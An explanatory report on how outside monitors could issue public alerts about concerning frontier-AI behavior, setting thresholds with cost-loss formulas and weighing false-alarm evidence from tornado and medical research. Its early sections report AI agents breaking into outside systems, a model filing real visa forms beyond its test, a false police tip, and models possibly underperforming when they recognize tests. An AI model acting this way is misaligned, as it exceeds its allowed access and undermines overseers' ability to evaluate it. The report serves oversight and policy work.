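# Public alerts about concerning AI behavior: setting thresholds, limiting false alarms and withdrawing warnings

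## What a public alert about AI behavior is and who could issue one

A public alert about AI behavior is a public message warning that an AI model may pose a danger now, sent so that someone will act on it. Weather services, health authorities and cybersecurity agencies have long sent such messages about storms, epidemics and software flaws. Doing the same for AI is a recent idea, and it mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Concerning behavior is anything such a model does, in a test or in use, that suggests it could cause serious harm or escape its operators' control. The question became practical in 2026, when AI agents (models that take actions on computers on their own) broke into outside companies' systems during tests. Developers can warn the public about their own models, but they have reasons not to, so much of the discussion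 is about monitors, bodies outside the developer that test or investigate models and could issue alerts.

A monitor rarely has conclusive evidence when it first notices concerning behavior. Researchers at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, reported in 2026 that a Qwen model, from a family developed in China, had tried to make an unauthorized connection to a Chinese server during a security test. A hidden instruction, a habit learned from the training data or a fault in the test setup could explain the attempt. In a November 17 letter to the Director of National Intelligence, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), senators conceded that the finding did not establish deliberate malicious behavior but still listed it among four reasons for a national defensive effort. A monitor with the same result could run more tests before issuing an alert, but everyone who uses the model would stay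 exposed in the meantime if the worst explanation is right. An early alert would wrongly accuse a company if the test setup was at fault, and it would give people a reason to doubt the next alert.

### Alerts and the messages that resemble them

A message is an alert if it warns of a danger that may exist now and that somebody can do something about. In early December 2026, major technology firms jointly urged companies to adopt new encryption standards as protection against AI's growing hacking abilities. According to PBS News' *Tech companies issue warning on AI threats to encryption and cybersecurity* (2026), the statement came hours after the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, had warned that current cybersecurity standards might soon be out of date. The firms' statement is a good example of how an alert can name an audience and an action. It is less useful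 as an example of an alert about AI behavior, because it concerned what attackers could do with AI and did not come from an outside monitor.

Much of what people call a warning about AI lacks one of the two ingredients. In an evaluation report, for example, a tester publishes measurements of a model and leaves readers to decide what to do about them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing institute, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. According to an article in Lawfare, it found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 was 12 times more likely than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to follow malicious instructions, such as sending phishing emails. That figure is a comparison between models, not a claim that anybody is in danger today, though a bank that runs R1-0528 might well treat it as a reason to switch the model off.

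An incident report goes to the authorities and describes something that has already happened. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic asked a model under test to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic reported the episode to the government and later disclosed it publicly, when there was nothing left for the public to do about it.

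A forecast warns of a future danger. An international alliance of intelligence agencies warned in June 2026 that AI models able to overwhelm the defenses of governments and businesses were months away, as Regan (2026) reported in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*. This forecast was close to an alert, since an organization that believed the agencies could have started strengthening its defenses the same day.

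An alert threshold is most easily confused with a developer's internal capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company has committed to adding safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published safety policies, nine of which contained such thresholds. OpenAI's policy had a "High" level for biology, which a model reaches if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI promised not to deploy a model at that level until the company had sufficiently reduced the risk. The company runs the test, judges the result and applies the remedy, and none of these steps requires it to tell the public. Most of these thresholds also measure what a model can do, while the behaviors that alarmed people in 2026 were things models did without instruction. Google DeepMind's policy was a partial exception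 because it included levels for misalignment, in which a model's aims differ from its developer's.

Developers have also begun to publish more about AI behavior. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, reported that in September 2026 OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents. Such a disclosure can work as an alert if it arrives while the danger lasts, but the company decides what to disclose and when.

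A monitor that wanted to issue its own alerts would need a threshold and a trigger. The threshold is the level of evidence or severity at which it issues an alert. The trigger is an observable event or measurement that counts as crossing that level. For example, if a monitor warns the public only when two independent teams have seen a model try to escape its test environment, the threshold is "independently confirmed escape attempts" and the trigger is the second team's log entry. If a monitor has a threshold but no trigger, such as "we will speak when we are seriously worried", outsiders can't check whether it followed its own rule.

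### Four outcomes

Once a monitor has either issued an alert or kept quiet, and the harmful event has either happened or not, there are four possibilities.

| | The harmful event happens | The harmful event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **The monitor issues an alert** | Hit | False alarm |
| **The monitor issues no alert** | Miss | Correct silence |

Forecasters summarize a warning system's record with two fractions:

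- False alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ (hits + false alarms)
- Probability of detection = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

The false alarm ratio is the share of alerts that were not followed by harm, and the probability of detection is the share of harmful events that were preceded by an alert. Suppose a monitor issues ten alerts. Harm follows three of them, and a fourth harmful event occurs without an alert. The false alarm ratio is 7/10, or 70%, and the probability of detection is 3/4, or 75%. If the monitor had required stronger evidence, it might have issued only four alerts, two of them followed by harm. Its false alarm ratio would have fallen to 50%, but it would have missed two of the four harmful events, so its probability of detection would also have fallen to 50%.

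Correct silences appear in neither fraction, which is convenient, because nobody knows how to count them for AI. The number depends on whether an occasion for silence is a day, a model release or a single test run. (A different statistic, the false alarm *rate*, divides false alarms by all the occasions on which nothing happened. It does need that count, and people often mix the two up.)

Alerts about AI are hard to score for two more reasons. First, an alert such as "this model may behave dangerously" names no event and no period, so it can never turn out true or false. Second, a successful alert can prevent the harm that would have shown it was right. If a developer withdraws a model the day after a warning and no harm follows, the alert goes in the table as a false alarm. Storm forecasters mostly avoid this problem because boarding up windows does not stop the storm.

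Nobody can yet calculate these fractions for AI behavior with any confidence, because there is no long record of warning signs and what followed them, though one may be starting. In October 2026 three US agencies, including the NSA, published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. According to Hoefer, the guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. The agencies also set up channels for sharing information about control incidents and near misses, which the guidance defines as events that did not become control incidents but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Hoefer expects such reports to show, over time, which events look alarming in evaluation but rarely lead to harm.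 A monitor would need that information to estimate its false alarm ratio before issuing an alert.

### Who watches frontier models

Government institutes probably have the best official view of AI behavior. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute test models, and American companies share information with the US government. Access before release has also grown. Easterly (2026), in *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I*, wrote in June that the president had signed an order for government review of new models. The institutes can see much less of Chinese models. Anyone can download and test those that are open-weight, meaning the developer has published their internal parameters, but the US government cannot watch them being built, as the Lawfare article pointed out.

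Nonprofit evaluators such as METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, can test any model on the market. Beyond that, they see only what developers agree to show them.

Commercial testers work for the developers and can see raw behavior while a test is running, but they may also have contributed to that behavior. According to an essay in Small Wars Journal (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all worked with the same Israeli startup, which may have inadvertently left a test environment connected to the public internet. A firm in that position would have to warn the public about its customers and possibly about its own mistake. Rival developers also do some testing, as Cohere did with Qwen, and have an interest in the result.

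Incident databases, such as the public AI Incident Database, collect reports that others have already made, largely from the press. They are useful for finding patterns but poorly suited to giving early notice. Journalists can talk to the people affected by a model's behavior, a source that the testers mostly lack. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. According to Hoefer, the company detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October and complained of a delay of roughly two months. A reporter can get that complaint from the police, but the company holds the logs that would explain the model's behavior.

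All of these outsiders therefore depend heavily on developers, who sometimes learn of problems late. OpenAI took several days to realize that its own agents were behind one of the summer's break-ins. The think tank CNAS (2026) cautioned that policymakers and the public may be seeing only a small part of the problem. If so, a low number of public alerts is weak evidence that little is going wrong.

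### Whether anyone has the job

No body appears to have a formal mandate to issue public alerts about AI behavior. A little-noticed national law might grant one, but none of the best-known arrangements sends information directly to the public. The closest provision is Article 90 of the European Union's AI Act, which lets a panel of independent scientists send a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission then decides what to tell the public.

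In the United States, information about AI incidents goes to the executive branch. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, has told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), one of the task force's leaders, Emil Michael, is building a system for companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules). At its first official meeting, on October 15, the task force considered no new laws or rules, but it commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. The report's subjects include "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super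 Intelligence Force*), so its demand for immediate disclosure rests on political pressure.

Congress may go further. Senators Cantwell and Rounds pressed the administration in October for mandatory safety standards and independent testing, according to Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*. By early December there were three serious bills on frontier AI. All three include a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a program of evaluations and a power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. A regulator that blocks a release would presumably have to explain why in public, and that explanation would be close to an alert. Blocking a release comes too late for a model that is already in use or that anyone can download, so a warning may be the main option left. The same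 article reported that the White House had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Those auditors will also see worrying results, but the deadline alone does not settle whether they may tell anyone but their client.

### The proposal for a weekly risks council

The most specific plan for an early-warning body appeared in an opinion essay that the Oman Observer printed without a byline on August 25, 2026. The writer mentions having led the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyberdefense agency, from 2021 to 2025. Jen Easterly was the agency's director in those years and is almost certainly the author. The Oman Observer credited no original publisher, but *The New York Times* is a reasonable guess because it published Easterly's June essay on AI oversight.

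Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026) calls for the federal government to convene an AI risks council every week. Technical leaders from the frontier developers would meet senior intelligence and security officials to review incidents, near misses and newly discovered capabilities, including intelligence on foreign models. They would ask what "the most dangerous plausible story" behind the signals might be, and what to do now if it were true. Each meeting would end in a classified assessment of the most likely scenarios, with the evidence for and against each, the gaps in knowledge and concrete steps. It would go to one senior White House official with the authority to order more testing, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly argues that this needs no new agency or statute, and points to a CISA program that already brought competing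 companies together to share threat information. That program had no regular schedule, and nobody was obliged to act on the results.

The case for the council rests on disasters that had visible warning signs. FBI agents flagged suspicious flight students before September 11, engineers warned about the space shuttle Challenger's seals in cold weather, and analysts predicted that a tsunami could overwhelm the defenses at Fukushima. Easterly argues that the signs were there and nobody assembled them in time. The examples are real, but they all come from the left-hand column of the table above. Nobody has counted the similar warnings that came to nothing, so we can't tell from these examples how often a council looking for the most dangerous plausible story would be wrong, though it would probably be often. Easterly accepts that not every warning justifies drastic action, and a false alarm that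 stays among a few dozen officials does far less harm than one on the evening news.

That privacy is also the plan's main limit as a warning system. A classified assessment can prompt the government to act, but a hospital or a bank can't act on it unless an official decides to publish part of it. Outsiders also couldn't check how accurate the council's assessments had been. Rebecca Hersman had proposed a similar body, an AI threat fusion center, in July in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026). A council like Easterly's might well be the first to know that a model had become dangerous, but someone would still have to decide when the evidence was strong enough to warn the public.

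## Choosing a threshold: the costs of false alarms and missed events

Deciding when evidence is strong enough to warn the public is partly a calculation. Weather forecasters and doctors face the same decision, and there is a standard way to work out the best threshold from the strength of the evidence, the frequency of real danger, and the harm done by false alarms and missed events. This method can be applied to AI without much trouble, but most of the necessary numbers don't exist yet.

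### Overlapping evidence

Signal detection theory deals with how to decide whether a noisy measurement means anything. Suppose a monitor scores each model by how often it tries to leave its test environment in a hundred runs. Dangerous models will tend to score higher, but a harmless model may score high because of a bug in the test, and a dangerous one may score low because it recognizes that it is being tested. The latter concern came up at the expert workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). Because the two groups' scores overlap, some harmless models will fall above any threshold the monitor chooses and some dangerous ones below it. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

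Only better evidence reduces both false alarms and missed events. Suppose a hypothetical test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If a monitor runs three such tests and issues an alert when at least two flag the model, it catches about 97% of dangerous models and wrongly flags only 0.7% of safe ones. This assumes the tests err independently, which is optimistic because three tests run in the same faulty environment will probably all be wrong together.

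### What a flag means

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms if dangerous models are rare. The table shows results for one hypothetical test, run once on each of 10,000 models, under two assumptions about how many are dangerous.

| | 1% are dangerous | 0.3% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 100 | 30 |
| Dangerous models the test flags | 90 | 27 |
| Safe models the test flags | 495 | about 499 |
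| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | about 15% | about 5.1% |

In general, if b is the base rate (the share of models that are dangerous), h the share of dangerous models the test catches and f the share of safe models it wrongly flags, the probability that a flagged model is dangerous is

p = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

The false alarm rate is the share of safe models that a test wrongly flags, while the false alarm ratio is the share of flags that are wrong. A test with a false alarm rate of 5% has a false alarm ratio of about 85% in the first column and 95% in the second, so a flag is far from 95% certain. The three-test version does much better. At a base rate of 0.3%, a flag from it would mean about a 29% chance of danger.

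### The cost-loss rule

Whether a 5% or 15% chance of danger justifies an alert depends on what is at stake. Let C be the cost of acting on an alert and L the loss that acting would prevent. If the monitor issues no alert, the expected loss is pL. If it issues one and everybody acts, the cost is C whether or not the danger was real. An alert is therefore the cheaper choice when pL is greater than C, or

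p > C/L

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) calculates the cost-loss ratio, C/L, for Aesop's shepherd boy. Six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they respond to his cry, so C is $60. A wolf would kill about three sheep worth $200 each, so L is $600 and C/L is 10%. The boy was therefore right to cry wolf whenever he thought the chance of one was above 10%, even though as many as 90% of his cries might then be false alarms. The villagers seem to have stopped responding at a false alarm rate of about 67%.

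In the invented test, suppose that acting on an alert costs 5 units and prevents a loss of 100. The rule then sets the threshold at 5%, so a monitor should issue an alert at 15% and even at 5.1%. Alerts issued at 5.1% would be wrong about nineteen times in twenty. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* illustrates the social difficulty. The boy gives an accurate probability, but the villagers find no wolf and call him an alarmist.

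### Adding credibility

The basic rule treats each alert as if nobody will remember it. A monitor that expects to issue more than one alert should also count what a mistake does to the next one. Let r be the share of people who comply with an alert, K the credibility the monitor loses through a false alarm, and M the credibility it loses through a miss. K and M are in the same units as C and L, and stand for the future losses people will suffer because they trust the monitor less. The expected costs are then:

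- With an alert: rC + (1 − r)pL + (1 − p)K
- Without an alert: pL + pM

In the first line, the people who comply pay C, those who don't comply remain exposed to the loss, and the monitor pays K if the danger turns out not to be real. Setting the two lines equal and solving for p gives the new threshold:

p* = (rC + K) / (rL + M + K)

With L = 100, C = 5 and r = 0.8, the threshold depends on K and M as follows.

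| K | M | Threshold p* | Issue an alert at 5.1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0% | Yes |
| 4 | 0 | 9.5% | No |
| 4 | 36 | 6.7% | No |

Once credibility is counted, the 5.1% case no longer justifies a warning, even if a miss loses nine times as much credibility as a false alarm. At a probability of 5%, a warning is nineteen times as likely to be a false alarm as silence is to be a miss, so M would have to be nineteen times K, or 76, to bring the threshold back down to 5%. M could be that large for a monitor that knew of a danger and kept quiet before a disaster. It would be close to zero if nobody ever found out what the monitor knew, which is a good reason for monitors to publish their thresholds and keep records that outsiders can inspect.

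False alarms may do less harm than monitors fear. According to *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why a false alarm happened.

When K and M are both zero, r drops out of the formula, so the monitor should keep its threshold at C/L even if a fixed share of people ignores every alert. Roulston and Smith reached the same result. They then let compliance depend on the share of false alarms. In their simplest version, every forecast probability is equally common and the share of people who comply equals the threshold itself, so a monitor that warns at 30% gets 30% compliance. The best threshold is then about 58% when acting costs almost nothing. Britain's Met Office used a similar threshold, 60%, for early warnings of severe weather, although that looks far too high under the basic rule.

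A monitor of AI shouldn't copy that figure. In the same model, raising the threshold helps much less when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms. It then cut expected cost by less than 5%, because almost no forecast was certain enough to persuade anybody. Evidence about AI behavior is seldom conclusive, so a monitor that waited for near certainty would issue hardly any alerts and would probably gain little trust.

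### Unknown base rates

Applying the rule requires a probability, and calculating that probability requires a base rate. With the invented test, a flag reaches the three thresholds in the table at base rates of 0.29%, 0.58% and 0.40% respectively. Nobody can tell whether 0.3% or 0.6% of frontier models are dangerous, and there may be too few frontier models for the question to have a statistical answer.

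Incident records help only a little. Jackson and colleagues point out that developers tend to publicize successes rather than failures, and that the common databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part. As AI spreads into ordinary criminal operations, it also gets harder to find attacks carried out without it for comparison, and so harder to tell how much AI has added.

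The tests' error rates are also uncertain, and there is reason to expect more misses than the invented test has. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models testing as a search for the highest level of danger a model can reach. Tests for levels above the model's real one never come back positive, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If the tests have a constant sensitivity s, the chance of noticing that a model has passed a danger level is 1 − e^(−sd), where d is how far past that level it already is. At the moment of crossing, d is zero and so is the chance of detection. With s = 1, the chance reaches 63% only when the model is a full unit past the level. The assumption that tests never overstate danger is too generous for behavior, since a faulty test environment can make a harmless model look alarming. But the lag in detection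 is probably real, and it makes a clean result weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

A monitor that has to guess the odds of a disaster should consider whether guessing too low or too high would be worse. The blog post *When should the fire alarm go off* compared the consequences of underestimating the odds by a factor of 20 with those of overestimating them by the same factor. In its examples, underestimating could be much worse, especially for events that were very unlikely and very bad. The post counted the expense of unnecessary precautions but included no equivalent of K, so the asymmetry is weaker for a monitor whose reputation would suffer from a false alarm.

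### Disputed losses

Estimates of L are no firmer. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates in dollars the harm that AI adds to cybercrime. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion. The paper's central estimate is that public access to the most advanced models adds about $68 billion a year in harm, or about $31 billion if AI-assisted defenders stop three quarters of the most common attacks. The researchers acknowledge that many of the inputs are their own guesses, and every dollar figure scales with the $500 billion. If L is uncertain by a factor of ten, so is C/L, and a 5% threshold could as easily be 2% or 20%.

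The disagreement is even wider about the worst outcomes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. Respondents also put a lot of probability on harm that was only substantial or severe, so they seem to have been more sure that harm would occur than how large it would be.

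The cost-loss rule uses the average loss, and a small chance of an enormous loss can account for most of that average. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the loss L is 100 and a 10% chance that it is 10,000. The average is 1,090, and with a cost C of 5, the threshold falls from 5% to about 0.5%. A monitor that believed the larger loss was possible would issue an alert about nearly every flagged model, while a skeptic with the same test results would issue none. More testing of the model wouldn't resolve their disagreement, because it is about the size of the loss.

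### Costs that fall on other people

In the basic rule, the person who bears the cost C also avoids the loss L. An AI monitor bears neither. The costs of its alert fall on the developer and on everyone who has to stop using the model, and they can be large. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. That figure covers only watching a model more closely.

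If a monitor cared only about its own reputation, C and L would drop out of the formula and its threshold would be K/(M + K). With K = 4 and M = 36, that is 10%, twice the best threshold for the public in the basic example. If nobody would blame the monitor for a miss, M would be zero and the threshold would be 100%, so it would warn only when it was certain. A group that raises money on the strength of its warnings may instead set its threshold too low, because its K may be close to zero or even negative.

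Cost-loss ratios also differ among members of the public. A bank that can switch to another model in an afternoon might sensibly act on a 1% chance of danger, while a hospital that has built its records system around the model might need 20%. At 5.1%, only the bank should act. Roulston and Smith argue that a forecaster who gives a plain yes or no makes a hidden assumption about everyone's costs and tolerance for false alarms. If the forecaster publishes the probability instead, each user can apply their own ratio. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, studied the question in the laboratory.

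### Irreversible harm

The cost-loss rule keeps average costs low over many decisions. A farmer who follows it will lose some crops to frost but still save money over twenty years. If a society suffers a catastrophe it cannot recover from, later decisions can't make up for the loss. This is a strong argument for a lower threshold when the harm would be permanent, since a monitor can withdraw a mistaken alert.

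The possibility of permanent harm does not justify ignoring K. If any small chance of such harm were enough to trigger an alert, every new frontier model might qualify, and people would soon stop listening. Permanent harm also makes it harder to learn from missed events. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for AI systems that could commit sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". The company notes that such sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed. A monitor that missed it would not discover the mistake in time to adjust its threshold.

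How soon the harm could begin may matter as much as how likely it is, because a monitor with a doubtful result can usually test again before it decides. Suppose a repeat test takes a week and would settle the question, and that if the danger is real, there is a one-in-ten chance that the harm begins within that week. At p = 5.1%, the expected loss from waiting is 0.051 × 0.1 × 100, or about 0.5 units. That is a tenth of the total loss from acting on an immediate alert, so the monitor should wait. If the harm could begin the same day, waiting would risk the whole loss, and there is little reason to wait.

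### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Given this uncertainty, a monitor might prefer to base its threshold on something it can measure rather than on probabilities, such as whether a model can break into a simulated company network. Developers' own safety policies mostly rely on capability thresholds like this. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sets out the arguments over whether they should. The alternative is a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Aviation regulators in the United States, for example, say that the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

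The main argument for risk thresholds is that they directly concern what people care about, which is the risk of harm. Capability thresholds don't account for the fact that an alarming ability may be available to few criminals or easy for defenders to counter. Risk thresholds also put different dangers in the same units. Without them, a developer might unwittingly tolerate a far greater chance of mass death from biological weapons than from cyberattacks. Committing to a number in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

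The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. There are few past incidents, and the worst events are rare. A company that wants to release a model also has an incentive to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty makes that easy to do. Even with perfect estimates, somebody would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and other industries are far from agreeing on that. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

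They recommended a compromise. A company should first choose a risk threshold, then trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm and work out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on day to day. If risk estimates improve, the company should use them more directly.

Companies largely adopted the second half of this advice without the first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that capability thresholds are still the usual criterion, with capability used as a proxy for risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 16% for setting a risk tolerance. OpenAI had defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but had not explicitly tied its capability thresholds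 to that definition. Many companies also compare new models with existing ones. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that this can make a steadily growing danger look normal, because each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last.

Two releases in April 2026 showed the weakness of letting each company set its own thresholds. Anterola and colleagues compared the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classified the model as "High" for cyber risk, added safeguards and restricted some access. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the result triggered nothing under it.

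The same researchers propose, as a common minimum, that a model needs stronger safeguards once its success rate on the full attack is distinguishable from zero, with the computing budget and number of attempts fixed in advance. To guard against a fluke, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. This adds less protection than it seems to, because a single success is enough to meet the requirement with the type of interval they chose. (For one success in ten attempts, the lower end is about 0.25%.) Still, an outside monitor could check this trigger, and using it doesn't require agreement on a dollar figure. The researchers could not propose a number for biological weapons because the evidence was too thin.

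Lawmakers have moved partway toward basing thresholds on risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk by the severity of the harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage), but they don't set a numerical threshold for its likelihood.

Developers are relying less on fixed triggers. Anthropic kept its capability thresholds but now says that it cannot give much advance detail on which evaluations will show that a model has passed them. Instead, it publishes Risk Reports that assess the overall danger. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, one reason for the change was that crossing a threshold under the old policy would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for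 frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, ideally amounting to a full evidence-based argument about risk. Such arguments can consider much more than a single test score, but they are harder for an outsider to check because there may be no agreed result that would prove the developer wrong.

For a monitor, the compromise of 2024 still seems the best starting point. It uses a trigger that others can observe, set at a level the monitor has justified with an explicit estimate of risk. A monitor should not adopt a developer's threshold unchanged, because mistakes have different consequences for the two. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" for biological risk while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model met that standard. If that precaution was unnecessary, OpenAI paid for some extra safeguards. A monitor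 that issued a public alert on the same evidence would also have risked its credibility.

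## Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings

In the threshold formula, K stood for the credibility a monitor loses through a false alarm, and a modest K raised the threshold from 5% to 9.5%. K matters only if people who have been through a false alarm respond less to the next warning. Researchers have tested this mostly on American tornado warnings, which are frequent and wrong about three times in four. Their results conflict, but false alarms probably do reduce response, usually not by much. In one set of laboratory experiments, the effect was much smaller once people could check an alarm against other evidence.

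### Disbelief and fatigue

The cry-wolf effect occurs when people respond less to warnings because earlier ones were false and they now believe them less. Alert fatigue occurs when people pay less attention because there are so many alerts, and it can set in even if every alert is true. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the cry-wolf effect in the 1980s by threatening volunteers with painful shocks and then canceling them. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* (2024), he found that every false alarm made the warning system seem less trustworthy.

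If people don't believe a monitor's alerts, it needs better evidence or a better explanation of its past mistakes. Issuing fewer alerts would cause it to miss more dangers and may not make it more credible. The monitor does need to send fewer alerts, including fewer true ones, when people have stopped paying attention because they receive too many. Adding a longer explanation to each alert would give these readers even more to read.

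Hospitals have a lot of experience with alert fatigue, because prescribing software interrupts doctors with alerts about allergies and drugs that interact badly, but they have been less good at measuring it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue in measurable terms, and that one used the number of alerts. Ten of the 22 reported how often doctors overrode alerts, but only three reported whether the doctors were right to. A high override rate is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, since doctors should dismiss irrelevant alerts. Ray and colleagues suggest diagnosing fatigue only when the rate of appropriate responses falls well below an established baseline and stays there after researchers have allowed for other causes, though nobody has validated this measure yet.

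One study of medical alerts shows why the diagnosis matters. Doctors wrongly overrode alerts about drug interactions more often than other kinds, although they overrode some other kinds more often overall. Doctors tired of alerts would probably have dismissed every kind at a similar rate, so these doctors may instead have underestimated how serious the interactions were. Making the alerts rarer would not correct that, and could remove some that would have prevented harm. Stating the severity more clearly might work better.

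### What people mean by a false alarm

The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period. The public uses the term less consistently. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010 and asked them to describe a false alarm.

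| What respondents meant | Share |
|---|---|
| A reasonable warning of something that did not happen as predicted | 41.1% |
| A warning without good cause, from an honest mistake to a lie | 35.2% |
| Could not say | 8.5% |
| A siren test or malfunction | 6.8% |
| Nothing happened (no further explanation) | 6.1% |
| There is no such thing as a false alarm | 2.3% |

People in the largest group gave examples such as a funnel cloud that never reached the ground. Some in the next group thought forecasters had lied to them. The Weather Service has no routine way of telling the public that a warning was a false alarm, or why, so people have to judge for themselves whether there was a good reason for it.

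An AI monitor would have the same problem with the term. Suppose it warns, on sound evidence, that a model has tried to escape its test environment, and no harm follows. If the monitor later calls the warning a false alarm, roughly a third of the public may take it to mean there was never any reason to worry. It would do better to say what it saw and why no harm followed. But the survey doesn't show that this would improve later response, since how people defined a false alarm did not significantly predict whether they took protective action.

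### The tornado records

The most worrying evidence concerns deaths and injuries. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado), holding other factors constant. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher. The pattern held when they calculated the ratio over different areas and periods. Longer notice had a benefit of about the same size, so they concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms in order to detect more tornadoes, or the reverse.

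Casualty figures don't rely on people to remember or admit what they did when the siren sounded, but they depend heavily on a few storms. Sutter and Simmons (2010), in a chapter of *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes* covering the same years, reported that only 347 of almost 21,000 tornadoes killed anybody, and that 41 of those caused half the deaths. They also found that tornadoes with 16 to 20 minutes' warning had 57% more expected deaths than tornadoes with no warning, even after adjusting for storm strength. Extra notice is unlikely to kill people, so these tornadoes were probably more dangerous in some way the adjustment missed. Areas with many false alarms could also differ from other areas in ways that a regression misses.

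Trainor and colleagues came closer to measuring behavior directly. They called people within weeks of a tornado or tornado warning, asked what they had done, and compared the answers with the local false alarm ratio over three years. Their coefficients imply that for each increase of ten percentage points in the ratio, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower. The effect is substantial, but other factors mattered at least as much. For example, households with an emergency plan had about twice the odds of acting as households without one.

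Yet people had little idea what their local ratio was. When asked to rate how common false alarms were from 1 to 10, almost two-thirds answered 1 or 2, although the true ratio was above 50% in most of the areas. The true ratio did not predict their answers once the researchers controlled for other factors, and their answers did not predict whether they took action. If the ratio did influence behavior, it must have done so without people noticing it. For example, they might have started waiting for a second sign of danger without deciding that the warnings were unreliable.

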